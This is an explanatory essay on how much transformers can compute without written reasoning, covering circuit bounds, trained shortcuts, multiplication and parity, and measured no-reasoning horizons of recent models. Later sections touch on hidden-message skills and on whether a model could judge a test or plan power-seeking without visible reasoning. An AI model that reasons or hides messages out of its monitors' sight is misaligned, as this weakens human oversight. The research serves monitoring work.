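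Some tasks have structure that allows a short description of what a sequence of steps does. A Rubik's cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, but a sequence of turns is fully described by where it sends the 48 stickers that can move. A general computer program has no such summary, and the obvious way to find out what it does to a particular memory state is to run it.

### Layers that grow with the logarithm of length

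*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a sufficient number of layers for recognizing regular languages when depth can grow with log *n*. The transformer repeats a block of eight layers once per round of the tree, then runs nine final layers. It recognizes a given regular language with the same weights at every input length, whereas earlier log-depth constructions, including the one by Liu and colleagues, needed different weights for each length.

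Much of each round is bookkeeping. Each position must compute a remainder from its position number to determine whether it still takes part, and it must clear old values from its vector so that they don't interfere with the next round. If every layer can have its own weights, a single layer can determine whether a position takes part, and the total falls to 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers, which is 45 layers for 1,024 items and 85 for a million.

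Solving the formula for length gives the number of items a model of fixed depth can handle. This is 64 for 32 layers and 262,144 for 80 layers, the depth of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it skips the rounding.) At these lengths, suitable weights are guaranteed to exist under the usual idealizations of average-hard attention and log precision, but the result doesn't rule out longer lists.

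The same paper also covers graph reachability. In each round, the model computes which nodes can reach each other along paths up to twice as long as before. One layer checks, for every triple of nodes *i*, *k* and *j*, whether *i* reaches *k* and *k* reaches *j*. The next layer checks, for each *i* and *j*, whether this holds for any *k*. The whole computation takes 18 layers plus two per round, so 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 layers for about two billion.

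However, the construction needs a blank token for every triple. A graph with 128 nodes takes about 2.1 million of them, and a context window of 256,000 tokens fits a graph of at most 63 nodes. The method therefore reaches the limit on context length long before the limit on layers. Some of the construction's attention heads also attend to later tokens, which the heads of text-generating models can't do.

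Merrill and Sabharwal compare depth with width and chain length. A fixed-depth model stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with *n* or it writes order log *n* tokens, so by this measure depth is the most efficient resource. In practice, though, someone has to build and train the deeper model, whereas an existing model can write a longer chain whenever it needs one. Log-depth transformers also can't evaluate arbitrary circuits or decide whether a set of Horn clauses (simple if-then rules) can all be true together, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution, which few theorists believe.

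### How many layers training needs

Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether training follows the formula by training transformers on random lists of even shuffles of five objects. The target at every position was the running product. They measured the longest list on which a model stayed at least 95% accurate and kept the best run for each setting. Training on long lists from the start failed, so they began with lists of length 2 and doubled the length in stages.

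Models with 6 to 24 layers fitted the line

layers = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8.

Every 4.8 extra layers doubled the length that a model could handle. Width had a much smaller effect. In six-layer models, doubling the width of the vectors added only about seven items. According to the fitted lines, a six-layer model with vectors of 512 entries handles 23 items, and reaching 46 would take either about five more layers or vectors roughly nine times as wide.

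They remark that the slope of 4.8 is close to the 4 in their construction, though slightly less efficient. The trained models still succeeded with fewer layers than the construction requires, using 6 instead of 25 for 23 items and 24 instead of 41 for 313 items.

The logarithmic shape of the fitted line agrees with the theory, but its constants depend heavily on how the models are trained. At 100 items the line gives about 16 layers. Liu and colleagues needed only seven layers for the same group at that length, using a smaller set of shuffles, and the eight-layer models of He and colleagues, described above, tracked about 110 items. Extending the line to a million items gives 80 layers, but that is a guess far outside the lengths that anyone trained on.

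### An unconditional bound at realistic sizes

The constructions show what is possible, but the theorems that rely on no unproved assumption might still rule something out at realistic lengths. The strongest candidate for models with several layers is the bound by Chen and colleagues, which applies to *L* layers only if the number of heads times the head size times the bits per entry is at most *n* to the power 1/16*ᴸ*.

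With one layer and a million tokens, that power of *n* is about 2.4. The bound therefore covers a model with one head, one number per head and two bits per number, since the product of these is 2, but not the 64-head model from the earlier example, whose product is 65,536.

For a model with 32 layers, the bound applies only if log₂ *n* is at least 2¹³², so writing down just the length of the prompt would take about 5 × 10³⁹ bits. The theorem also requires *L* to be at most roughly log log *n*, and for a million tokens log₂ log₂ *n* is about 4.3. The theorem therefore has no consequence for a 32-layer model at any length people will ever use, and it can't support a claim that a current model needs written steps.

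### Automata that need no tree

Many automata can be simulated with less depth than the tree uses. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length, and they show that constant-depth shortcuts are surprisingly common.

The proof uses a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes from 1965, which splits every finite automaton into a cascade of simple parts. The analogy in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) is a program that changes its variables:

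- It can set a variable once, as in `let x = 4`.
- It can overwrite a variable with a new value.
- It can update a variable from its own value, as in `x = x + 5`, where the variable counts around a cycle.
- It can swap variables with each other.

Attention handles overwriting by finding the latest write, and cyclic updates by adding them up and taking the remainder. Neither needs more layers as the program gets longer. Unrestricted swaps among five or more variables can produce any shuffle of five objects, and as explained earlier, no constant-depth method can track a sequence of such shuffles if TC0 and NC1 differ.

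A constant depth can still be large. The bound on the depth of the general constant-depth solution is proportional to |*Q*|² log |*Q*|, where |*Q*| is the number of states. For 12 states that is around 500 layers, before any constant factor, while a tree over a million items has 20 rounds. The tree's depth grows with input length, but it might still be shallower than the constant-depth solution at every realistic length.

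Special cases can need far fewer layers. One example is a walker on a row of nine cells with a wall at each end, where a step into a wall does nothing. Adding up the steps can give the wrong position, because some steps may have had no effect. But suppose that, ignoring the walls, a stretch of steps ends eight cells to the right of where it began and never goes further right on the way. Then the walker must be at the right wall, wherever it started. A model can use running sums to find the last contact with a wall and ignore everything before it. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for a row of any size. In trained models, they found attention heads that averaged evenly over the past and others that singled out the wall contacts, as in their proof.

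### Shortcuts that training finds

Liu and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers to predict the states of 19 automata at every position in random sequences of 100 inputs. They varied the number of layers from 1 to 16 and made 20 runs for each setting. For every automaton, some model with far fewer layers than inputs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences. Memorization can't explain this, because there are more than 10³⁰ possible sequences.

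| Task, 100 steps | Constant-depth solution? | Layers at which the best run passed 99% | Median accuracy at that depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker on nine cells | yes | 2 | 100% |
| Parity | yes | 2 | 83% |
| Symmetries of a square | yes | 3 | 99.7% |
| Even shuffles of four objects | yes | 10 | 74% |
| All shuffles of four objects | yes | 13 | 91% |
| Even shuffles of five objects | no, if TC0 differs from NC1 | 7 | 77% |
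| All shuffles of five objects | no, if TC0 differs from NC1 | 13 | 91% |

Liu and colleagues read these results as agreeing with the theory, since more complex groups took more layers. That is right for the easy tasks. But the even shuffles of four objects took more layers than the even shuffles of five, although the larger group contains the smaller one and only the smaller one has a constant-depth solution. They suggest that a larger group may give the model more informative targets. The circuit class of a task did not predict the number of layers needed at 100 steps.

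Training was unreliable, as the median column shows. Two layers were enough for parity in the best run, but half of the runs scored below 83% accuracy. Some runs lost accuracy as training went on.

The layer counts also suggest that the models did more than combine items in pairs. Six rounds of pairing cover 64 items, so a six-layer model limited to pairing would have to guess on the last 36 of 100 positions, yet the best six-layer model got 98.8% of the products of even shuffles of five objects right. Each layer has eight attention heads, so a position can receive several earlier results at once and combine more than two stretches.

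### Trees and parity inside trained models

Accuracy alone doesn't show which method a model uses. Li, Guo and Andreas trained Pythia and GPT-2 models to track shuffles of three and five objects, using a million sequences of length 100, and then examined the models' internals. They considered four methods: applying the shuffles one by one, one per layer; a constant-depth method, which exists for three objects; the tree; and the tree combined with a separate count that determines whether the resulting shuffle is odd or even.

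Each method should leave a recognizable pattern across the model's layers. The researchers changed the first shuffle in a list, which changes the answer. They then ran the model on the changed list but copied in the vectors that the original list had produced at the first few positions in one layer. If the original answer came back, the model was still using information in those vectors. If a model applies one shuffle per layer, the number of early positions that no longer matter should grow by one with each layer. If it combines shuffles in a tree, that number should double with each layer.

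It doubled in every kind of model they tried. They also trained simple classifiers to read the current state from each layer's vectors, and the share of positions where this worked grew roughly exponentially with depth. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation or of the constant-depth method for three objects, although transformers can in principle implement the latter.

Some models used the plain tree and others the tree with the parity count. In the second group, some attention heads in the early layers attended to the odd shuffles, which a model must do to count them. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Training a model first to predict only the parity made it more likely to learn the tree with the parity count. Pythia models already trained on ordinary text mostly used the plain tree.

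Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a model using a given method would show these traces, but that the traces don't prove it uses exactly that method. They also leave open whether language models track events in a story in the same way. But their result is evidence against the idea that a model answering without written steps silently runs through the same steps, one per layer.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

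Tracking shuffles has a clean structure, and the models were trained on it directly. Models trained on general text handle ordinary sums less cleanly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traces their arithmetic to individual neurons and concludes that they rely on a large set of heuristics, none of which is likely to work for all possible results. Related work that it cites found that a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game also relies on many heuristics, but there they are enough to get the moves right.

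In a toy example, two partial rules can combine to give the right answer to 47 + 36. One applies when the first number is between 45 and 49 and the second is between 35 and 39, and it supports every answer from 80 to 88. The other applies when the last digits are 7 and 6, and it supports every answer ending in 3. Only 83 fits both. Neither rule computes the sum, and no carry passes from one digit to the next.

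Rules of this kind don't automatically extend to larger numbers. With bands of five, adding two numbers below 100 takes 400 rules of the first type, adding two below 1,000 takes 40,000, and adding two below a million takes 40 billion. A model could be right on nearly all two-digit sums and have no rules that cover six-digit ones.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a more systematic way to compute some parts of a sum. If a model places the ten possible last digits around a dial, it can add digits by adding angles. For 7 + 6, moving seven steps from 0 and then six more ends at 3, the last digit of 13. The same method works for every pair of digits, so the model needs no separate rule for each.

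Circuit theory does not imply any of this. Addition is in AC0, so shallow circuits can compute it exactly at any length, but models trained on text seem to learn neither such a circuit nor the carrying method taught in school.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Learned shortcuts can fail when the inputs change. Liu and colleagues trained models to compute the parity of random 40-bit strings in which each bit was 1 with probability one half, then tested them on strings of the same length with different shares of 1s. Accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from one half and was lowest for strings whose number of 1s had been rare in training.

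One would expect this from a model that counts the 1s and then looks up whether that count is odd. Fewer than one in a thousand random 40-bit strings have fewer than 10 or more than 30 ones. A model that has rarely seen a total of 35 has little chance to learn that 35 is odd, because its lookup contains no general rule about odd numbers. A method that flips one bit of memory at every 1 doesn't need the total. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory, kept perfect accuracy on all of these strings.

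Length causes the same problem. Models trained on 40 bits did much worse on longer strings, up to 128 bits, partly because they had never seen the later positions. The LSTM made no mistakes. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped the models but didn't fix the problem. Li, Guo and Andreas saw a similar drop for shuffles. Their models were almost perfect up to about the length of the training lists and then failed abruptly, and those that relied on the parity count tended to fail sooner.

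*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tests this with sequences of up to 64,000 state changes. Transformers trained directly on its tasks failed to generalize to longer sequences even on the easiest level, where a program sets each variable only once. Recurrent networks generalized on that level and the next two. The strongest Gemini, Claude and GPT models it tested did well when variables were set or overwritten. When variables depended on their own old values or swapped places, accuracy fell as the sequences got longer, to nearly zero on the hardest problems. This decline could come from a shortcut that stops working on longer sequences, or from occasional mistakes in a long series of otherwise correct steps.

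Written steps can remove the need for a shortcut. Liu and colleagues had the model write the current state after each input bit, so that it only had to combine the last state with one new bit, and they biased its attention towards recent tokens. The model then stayed accurate on unusual strings and on longer ones. Both changes mattered. Without the bias, writing the states did not improve accuracy on longer strings, because the model could keep counting instead of using the written states.

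Even a model that does use its steps may learn them only up to a certain length. One example is the one-layer model mentioned earlier, which follows one object through a list of shuffles. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* also proves that repeatedly training this model on its own longer chains can double that length at each stage, up to the maximum its vectors allow.

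The number of steps in a person's description of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether the task needs reasoning tokens. A hundred shuffles look like a hundred steps, but seven layers can combine them. A high score without written steps is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model doesn't need them. If we tested the parity models only on random strings of 40 bits, we would conclude that they don't need to write anything down. Yet the same models could well give the wrong answer for a string with only three 1s, and the random test would not reveal this.

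## Tasks one pass could solve but trained models do not

Long multiplication produces one shifted row for each digit of the second number and then adds the rows. Threshold circuits can add *n* numbers in constant depth, so multiplying two *n*-digit numbers is in TC0. Parity is also in TC0, though not in AC0. At log precision, circuit theory therefore gives no reason for a transformer to need written steps on either task. But transformers trained only on questions and answers often do badly on both, and they usually do much better when they write out the steps.

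### Multiplication with the working removed

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on multiplying two four-digit numbers without writing out steps, with five solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 got 2% right and GPT-4 got 4%, and neither solved any five-digit problems. With written steps, GPT-4 got 77% right at four digits and 44% at five, but only 3% at seven and 0% at nine. Both models are now several generations old. MathGLM, a family of models trained on arithmetic, did much better without steps. Its 100-million-parameter version solved 80% of four-digit and 56% of five-digit problems, and its 2-billion-parameter version solved 95% and 90%.

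In their main experiment, Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an old model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, on 808,000 problems of each length. One copy learned from problems and answers alone. Another first learned to write out the long multiplication, which for 12 × 34 is 48 + 360, with the digits in reverse order so that the units come first. The researchers then removed the working from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, until the model had to go straight from 12 × 34 to 408.

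| Digits in each number | Tokens in the full chain | Accuracy, writing all steps | Accuracy, trained only on answers | Accuracy after gradual removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The models in the last column wrote no steps and had the same architecture and size as the models trained only on answers. Good weights for answering directly therefore existed, and ordinary training did not find them. Memorization can't explain the result, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers. (The models still wrote each product one digit at a time, so a nine-digit problem took up to 18 forward passes, and each pass could use the answer digits before it.)

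The procedure is delicate. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per epoch (one pass through the training data). When they removed sixteen, training on seven-digit numbers collapsed and did not recover. They also had to reset the optimizer, the part of the training software that adjusts the weights, after each removal. Removing tokens from the end of the chain worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. They suspect that the model can spread the work of early steps across all the prompt's positions, whereas late steps depend on earlier ones and leave only a few positions for the work. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed, and one solved the task while the other failed.

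GPT-2 Small could not learn to do entirely without the chain for eleven-digit numbers. With part of the chain left in place, it got over 70% right and ran four times as fast as with the full chain. The gains were also smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, scored 38% after training on answers alone, 51% after gradual removal of the steps, and 68% when it wrote the steps out. For Phi-3, another open model, the figures were 28%, 31% and 74%. We can't tell from these results whether the remaining gap comes from a limit on what one pass can compute or from training that again missed a solution.

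Models may not need intermediate steps even during training. Deng and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits directly by mixing shorter and longer problems.

### Why the middle digits fail

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the smallest model that showed the contrast, a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer, trained from scratch on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems. When the reasoning tokens were gradually removed during training, the model got all 1,000 test problems right. When trained only on answers, it got about 1% right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. It also got only about 1% of its training problems right, so overfitting does not explain the failure. Training for 60 epochs instead of 13 did not help,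 and neither did using a model with 12 layers and eight heads.

That 1% is much lower than the 29% that Deng and colleagues measured at the same length. They started with a model pretrained on ordinary text and trained it on ten times as many problems, so how badly direct training fails depends on the setup.

Multiplication is difficult because a digit of the answer can depend on many digits of the inputs. In 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carry, which gives 4. For two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right already depends on ten products of digits, four in its own column and six through carries.

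The model trained only on answers quickly learned the last two digits and the first. The first digit is easy because the leading digits of the two numbers nearly determine it. For example, a number in the 8,000s times one in the 5,000s lies between 40 and 54 million. The model later learned the third digit from the right, but it never learned the four in the middle. Its error on those four stopped falling even though they were the only digits left to improve.

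The model whose steps were removed gradually multiplied in two layers. In the first, each head attended to one digit from each number, so the vector at that position carried information about their product. In the second, the position that produced an answer digit collected the products it needed. Bai and colleagues checked this by changing single input digits and measuring the effect on every answer digit. The middle digits responded to the inputs that matter in this model but not in the failed one. A linear formula also predicted the column total, including the carry, far more accurately from this model's vectors than from the failed model's.

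Bai and colleagues then trained the two-layer model without a chain of thought, but with an added target that required two second-layer heads to predict the column total at each answer digit. This model got 99% of the products right. The result supports their diagnosis that ordinary training gets stuck before it learns the connections between distant digits. However, the column total is itself an intermediate result that the researchers supplied, so the model still had to learn an intermediate step, even though it never wrote one down. They acknowledge that this target fits only multiplication.

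*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis. It attributes the long-range dependencies to writing numbers in a single line. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the task by applying a local rule repeatedly. On this account, written steps are only partly effective because they allow more computation but keep the numbers in a line. The grid may well be a better way to build a multiplier, but the local rule needs more rounds as the numbers get longer, so the small network resembles a chain of written steps more than a forward pass of fixed depth. The result doesn't explain why training misses the two-layer solution that Bai and colleagues found.

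Some recent commercial models do solve such problems, but Bai and colleagues point out that these models may be using external tools. A correct product from one of them is therefore weak evidence about what its forward passes can do.

### Parity and sharp minima

Parity is an even earlier example of the gap between what a transformer can compute and what training finds. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but found that training could not reach such a solution in practice. Small changes to one of its weights made its error much larger. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) mentions the general possibility that a model is large enough for a task but that its loss landscape, meaning its error as a function of its weights, keeps gradient descent from finding the best weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights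 in small steps that reduce the error.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty through sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a particular string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of that length. For strings of 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority, and 1 for the function that returns the first bit.

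Attention handles high sensitivity poorly because it averages. In a string of 1,000 bits, flipping one bit changes the share of ones by only 0.001, and the network has to turn this difference into the opposite answer. The two-layer construction described earlier does so by attending to the position that matches the number of ones, using the score 2*xy* − *y*². If the weight 2 drifts to 2.004, the model attends to position 501 for a string with 500 ones, and the answer flips. For 30 bits with 15 ones, the weight would have to grow by more than 3% to cause the same mistake.

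Hahn and Rofin prove that every transformer that computes parity on long inputs is sensitive to small changes in its weights, if its vectors are much wider than it is deep, as in real models. They measure sharpness, which is the average squared change in the model's output when a small random nudge moves all its weights. If the outputs are +1 and −1, the sharpness on long enough inputs is at least the average sensitivity (the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped) divided by *n*, minus a term that shrinks quickly as the vectors get wider. This holds however small the nudge is. For parity, the bound is close to 1, which is the sharpness we would see if the nudged model output 0, halfway between yes and no, on every string. For majority, average sensitivity grows only with the square root of *n*, so the bound approaches zero and doesn't show that majority has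 the same problem.

They then trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs per length, and kept the runs that succeeded. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and barely grew for majority, the first bit and the average of the bits. In runs on 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the model's error fell to zero. This fits the idea that the solution for parity sits in a narrow valley.

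Written steps remove the sharpness. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, each new token depends only on the previous one and one input bit, so its sensitivity stays constant however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin prove this for every finite automaton, and in their experiment the sharpness of a parity model with steps was still low at a length of around 300. This benefit is unrelated to circuit depth. Others have proved that gradient descent can learn parity with written steps, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* notes. Tokens that carry no reasoning can also help a model learn parity, as discussed in the next section.

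The theorem describes the loss landscape but not the path that training takes through it, and it covers models with bidirectional attention, unlike the models that generate text. It also applies only in the limit of long inputs. Amiri and colleagues show that the average sensitivity of multiplication grows in proportion to input length, whereas addition, which transformers learn much more easily, has low sensitivity. That fits the general pattern, but two four-digit numbers are a very short input, so the theorem does not predict that training should fail on them.

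Amiri and colleagues also find that, among regular languages, exactly those outside AC0 face this barrier. AC0 is smaller than TC0, the limit of what a log-precision pass can express, so training on regular languages becomes difficult inside that limit.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a randomly initialized transformer almost surely computes a function with some strings of low sensitivity. It concludes that functions without such strings, including parity, are provably unlearnable. But small transformers do learn parity on strings of 25 or even 100 bits, so this conclusion must apply to longer inputs or to a stricter sense of learning.

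### Tasks that give training no early signal

Training improves a model gradually, so it needs some partial rule that is better than guessing. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines a task's globality degree to measure how much of the input such a rule needs. The degree is the smallest number of input positions that give some information about the answer when the model also knows how often each token occurs in the whole input. The information can be slight, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n* as the input length *n* grows.

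A model might have to learn the parity of ten particular bits in a string of 100 without knowing which ten matter. Any nine of them give no information about the answer, so the globality degree is 10. A model that has found nine still does no better than guessing, and there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten bits from 100. If the training examples include the running parity of the ten bits, the globality degree falls to 2, because each step depends only on the previous parity and one more bit.

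This does not explain why the parity of a whole string is hard, because Abbe and colleagues' definition treats the number of 1s as given, and that number determines the parity. The sensitivity argument is needed to explain that case.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They prove one direction for a single task. The input describes a graph with *n* levels of three nodes each, with links from each level to the next and from the last back to the first. The model must decide whether the links form one large cycle or three separate ones. Hiding the links between any two neighbouring levels makes the two cases look exactly the same, so the model can't do better than guessing without taking all the levels into account. The paper proves that a polynomial-size transformer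 with random initial weights does essentially no better than guessing after any polynomial amount of gradient descent.

Each level of links is a permutation of three objects, and the task is to decide whether the permutations cancel out. This is the word problem of a solvable group, so it is in TC0. Shallow circuits can therefore solve the task, but gradient descent provably can't learn to do it directly under the theorem's assumptions about training.

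Abbe and colleagues extend the theorem to show that the barrier remains when models can write polynomially many tokens but get no guidance on what to write. On a related task, where graphs have one or two cycles and no levels, their 10-million-parameter model failed to learn graphs of 14 nodes or more within 100,000 training iterations. Models learned the task easily when the training examples supplied the right steps, a node-by-node walk around the cycle. The theorem is about random starting weights, so it does not apply directly to commercial models, which start their reasoning training after learning from large amounts of text, much of it with worked steps.

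A model trained on correct intermediate steps can still learn a method that fails on longer problems. One model trained on walks of six nodes failed on walks of twelve. When Abbe and colleagues hid all but the most recent node from the model at each step, it handled the longer walks. The same change let models trained on the parity of up to 30 bits handle 50 to 55 bits.

### How many examples the steps save

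Reasoning steps can also reduce the number of training examples a model needs, called the sample complexity. This is the number after which, with high probability, a learner's error is within a chosen margin of the lowest error any of its candidate rules can achieve. *CoT Information* (2025) defines a version for learning with chains of thought, in which each example includes a question, a chain and an answer, but only mistakes in the answer count.

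If a learner sees only answers, and one of its candidate rules is always right, the standard bound on the number of examples it needs is the logarithm of the number of rules divided by the allowed error. With a million candidate rules and a 1% error, that is about 1,400 examples, ignoring a term for the confidence level. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers a model that applies the same next-token rule *T* times to reach its answer. The number of examples needed often has to grow with *T* if only the final answers are visible, but depends only on the complexity of the next-token rule if the chains are visible too. An earlier bound for visible chains, from 2025, grew with the logarithm of *T*.

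For example, an automaton with three states and two input symbols has a transition table with six entries, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible tables. One chain that uses every entry reveals the whole table. A final state takes one of only three values, so a learner that sees only final states needs at least six examples, and usually more, to distinguish all 729 tables.

These theorems concern how much information the examples contain, not whether gradient descent can use it. The two-layer multiplication model could not fit even its 80,800 training problems, so a lack of information can't be the only reason it failed.

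### Inside and outside the class

A log-precision transformer that solves a task outside TC0 by writing out steps needs those steps to get every long input right. But models can also fail without their steps on tasks inside TC0, such as multiplication, parity, and the A4 × Z5 group task, whose shallow solution the earlier models missed.

The explanations also differ on which tasks should be hard. All three tasks in this table are in TC0. The last column shows whether a constant-bandwidth model, in Tomlinson and colleagues' sense, can solve the task without written steps. The globality degrees for whole-string parity and majority follow from the definition, which takes the number of 1s as given.

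| Task | Average sensitivity | Globality degree | Constant bandwidth is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity of all *n* bits | *n* | 1 | yes |
| Parity of *k* chosen bits, *k* at most *n*/2 | *k* | *k* | yes |
| Majority of *n* bits | order √*n* | 1 | no |

Majority is hard only by the bandwidth measure. But earlier work that Hahn and Rofin cite found that transformers trained specifically on majority do well even on strings longer than those in training. This makes it more likely that GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on majority fell to chance without reasoning tokens, had never learned to count in one pass.

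A model's need for written steps can therefore change with further training, even if its architecture stays the same. GPT-2 Small needed 246 tokens of working for nine-digit multiplication until Deng and colleagues trained it to do without them. It then answered 11 times as fast, which gives developers a reason to remove the steps. Deng and colleagues list the loss of interpretable steps as a limitation of their method. For tasks inside TC0, the circuit bounds do not guarantee that a model will keep writing out its steps.

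## What current models can do without reasoning text

Researchers can't determine from the theorems how much a particular model can do without reasoning text, but they can test it by making the model answer directly. The results change quickly. In the test described above, GPT-4 solved 4% of four-digit multiplication problems without steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave such problems to newer models with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.2 got 33% right while GPT-5.5 got 98.5%. The researchers caution against using these figures to rank models, because they accessed the models through an outside service and could not control how each provider ran them.

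### Horizons in minutes and in tokens

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors, compares models of different ages by how long a person would take over the questions that each model can answer without a chain of thought (CoT). The work extends earlier measurements by co-author Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-relevant skills such as hiding messages in text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning in writing before they answered.

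The researchers rated each question's difficulty in two ways. One is the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. Some benchmarks came with these times, and for others the researchers timed people in small trials. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times.

The other rating uses o3-mini, an older reasoning model from OpenAI. The model attempted every question eight times, and a question's rating is the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. The researchers dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, and they report that other models rarely solved these without reasoning.

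For each model, they then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0% as questions get harder on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon is the difficulty at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model that correctly answers 80% of half-minute questions and 20% of 18-minute questions has a horizon of 3 minutes, which is six times half a minute and a sixth of 18 minutes.

| Difficulty rating | GPT-5.5's horizon | Doubling time (95% interval) | Trend extended to 2028 | Trend extended to 2030 |
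| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days (167 to 691) | about 7 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| o3-mini reasoning tokens | about 1,500 | 437 days (341 to 571) | about 3,700 | about 12,000 |

The interval for growth in the human-time horizon is wide, from 1.4-fold to 4.6-fold a year. The interval for tokens looks tighter partly because Ward and colleagues modelled the uncertainty in human times but not in token counts. The trend roughly held when they dropped any single model, kept only questions with measured human times, or added tasks with longer answers and several turns. The doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days across individual subject areas.

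METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had earlier measured horizons on software tasks where models could reason in text, and found that they doubled every 182 days. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends diverge after GPT-4, and they conclude that most of the gains since then have come from reasoning in text. The two measurements also use different tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

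The horizon may be too high because the model might have memorized answers that would take a person, say, three minutes to work out. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, and they expect the headline figure to track reasoning well but imperfectly. The horizon may also be too low, because reasoning models rarely have to give short answers immediately and might do better with other prompts.

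### Why minutes do not measure depth

Two tasks that take a person equally long can need circuits of very different depths. Counting 90 ballots at two seconds each takes three minutes, but a single majority gate can decide the vote. Following 36 shuffles of five cards at five seconds each also takes three minutes, but a circuit that combines the shuffles in pairs needs six rounds. If a small program takes three minutes to run by hand, there might be no way to shorten the work.

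A rising horizon does not refute the theorems, because GPT-2 and GPT-5.5 are different networks. A newer network with more layers or better weights can handle harder questions and still fail at some greater length. The TC0 bound would still hold if the horizon reached 25 minutes or a whole day. If the horizon stopped rising, that would not confirm the bound either, since training could be the cause.

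The token rating is more relevant to whether reasoning tokens are needed, because it counts written steps. Without reasoning text, GPT-5.5 answers about half of the questions on which o3-mini wrote 1,500 tokens, so a stronger model can often do without those tokens. But the rating uses o3-mini's shortest success in at most eight attempts, all written in its own style, and a much shorter chain might have been enough even for o3-mini.

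These numbers can be used to test claims about particular models, such as the claim that a model cannot plan something complicated without writing the plan down. Ward and colleagues judge that three minutes might be enough for some single decisions, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too little for complex long-term plans to gain power.

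### Chaining facts

The question "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" combines two facts, each called a hop. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) switched off reasoning in 15 open models and tested them on chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. They removed chains that a model could answer without combining the facts.

In one condition, the models had to recall the facts from memory. The researchers first tested each fact separately and left out any chain with a fact the model didn't know. In another condition, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, so the models couldn't rely on memory. The figures below are for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three families of large open models.

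| Number of facts | Facts in the prompt, invented names | Facts in memory | Facts in both, real names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 37% to 64% | |
| 6 | 4% to 29% | 2% to 6% | 36% to 71% |

With four facts, accuracy from memory was already at most 12%, while Kimi still got 81% right from the prompt.

No circuit bound explains this gap, because a chain of two or four facts takes two or four lookups and these models have dozens of layers. The more likely cause is where the model stores its facts. If the layers that recall birth years come before the layer at which the model has worked out that the director is Steven Spielberg, it can't use them to look up his birth year. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites an experiment by Biran and colleagues that supports this account. In that experiment, copying a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one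 corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Facts in the prompt don't have this problem, because every layer can attend to them.

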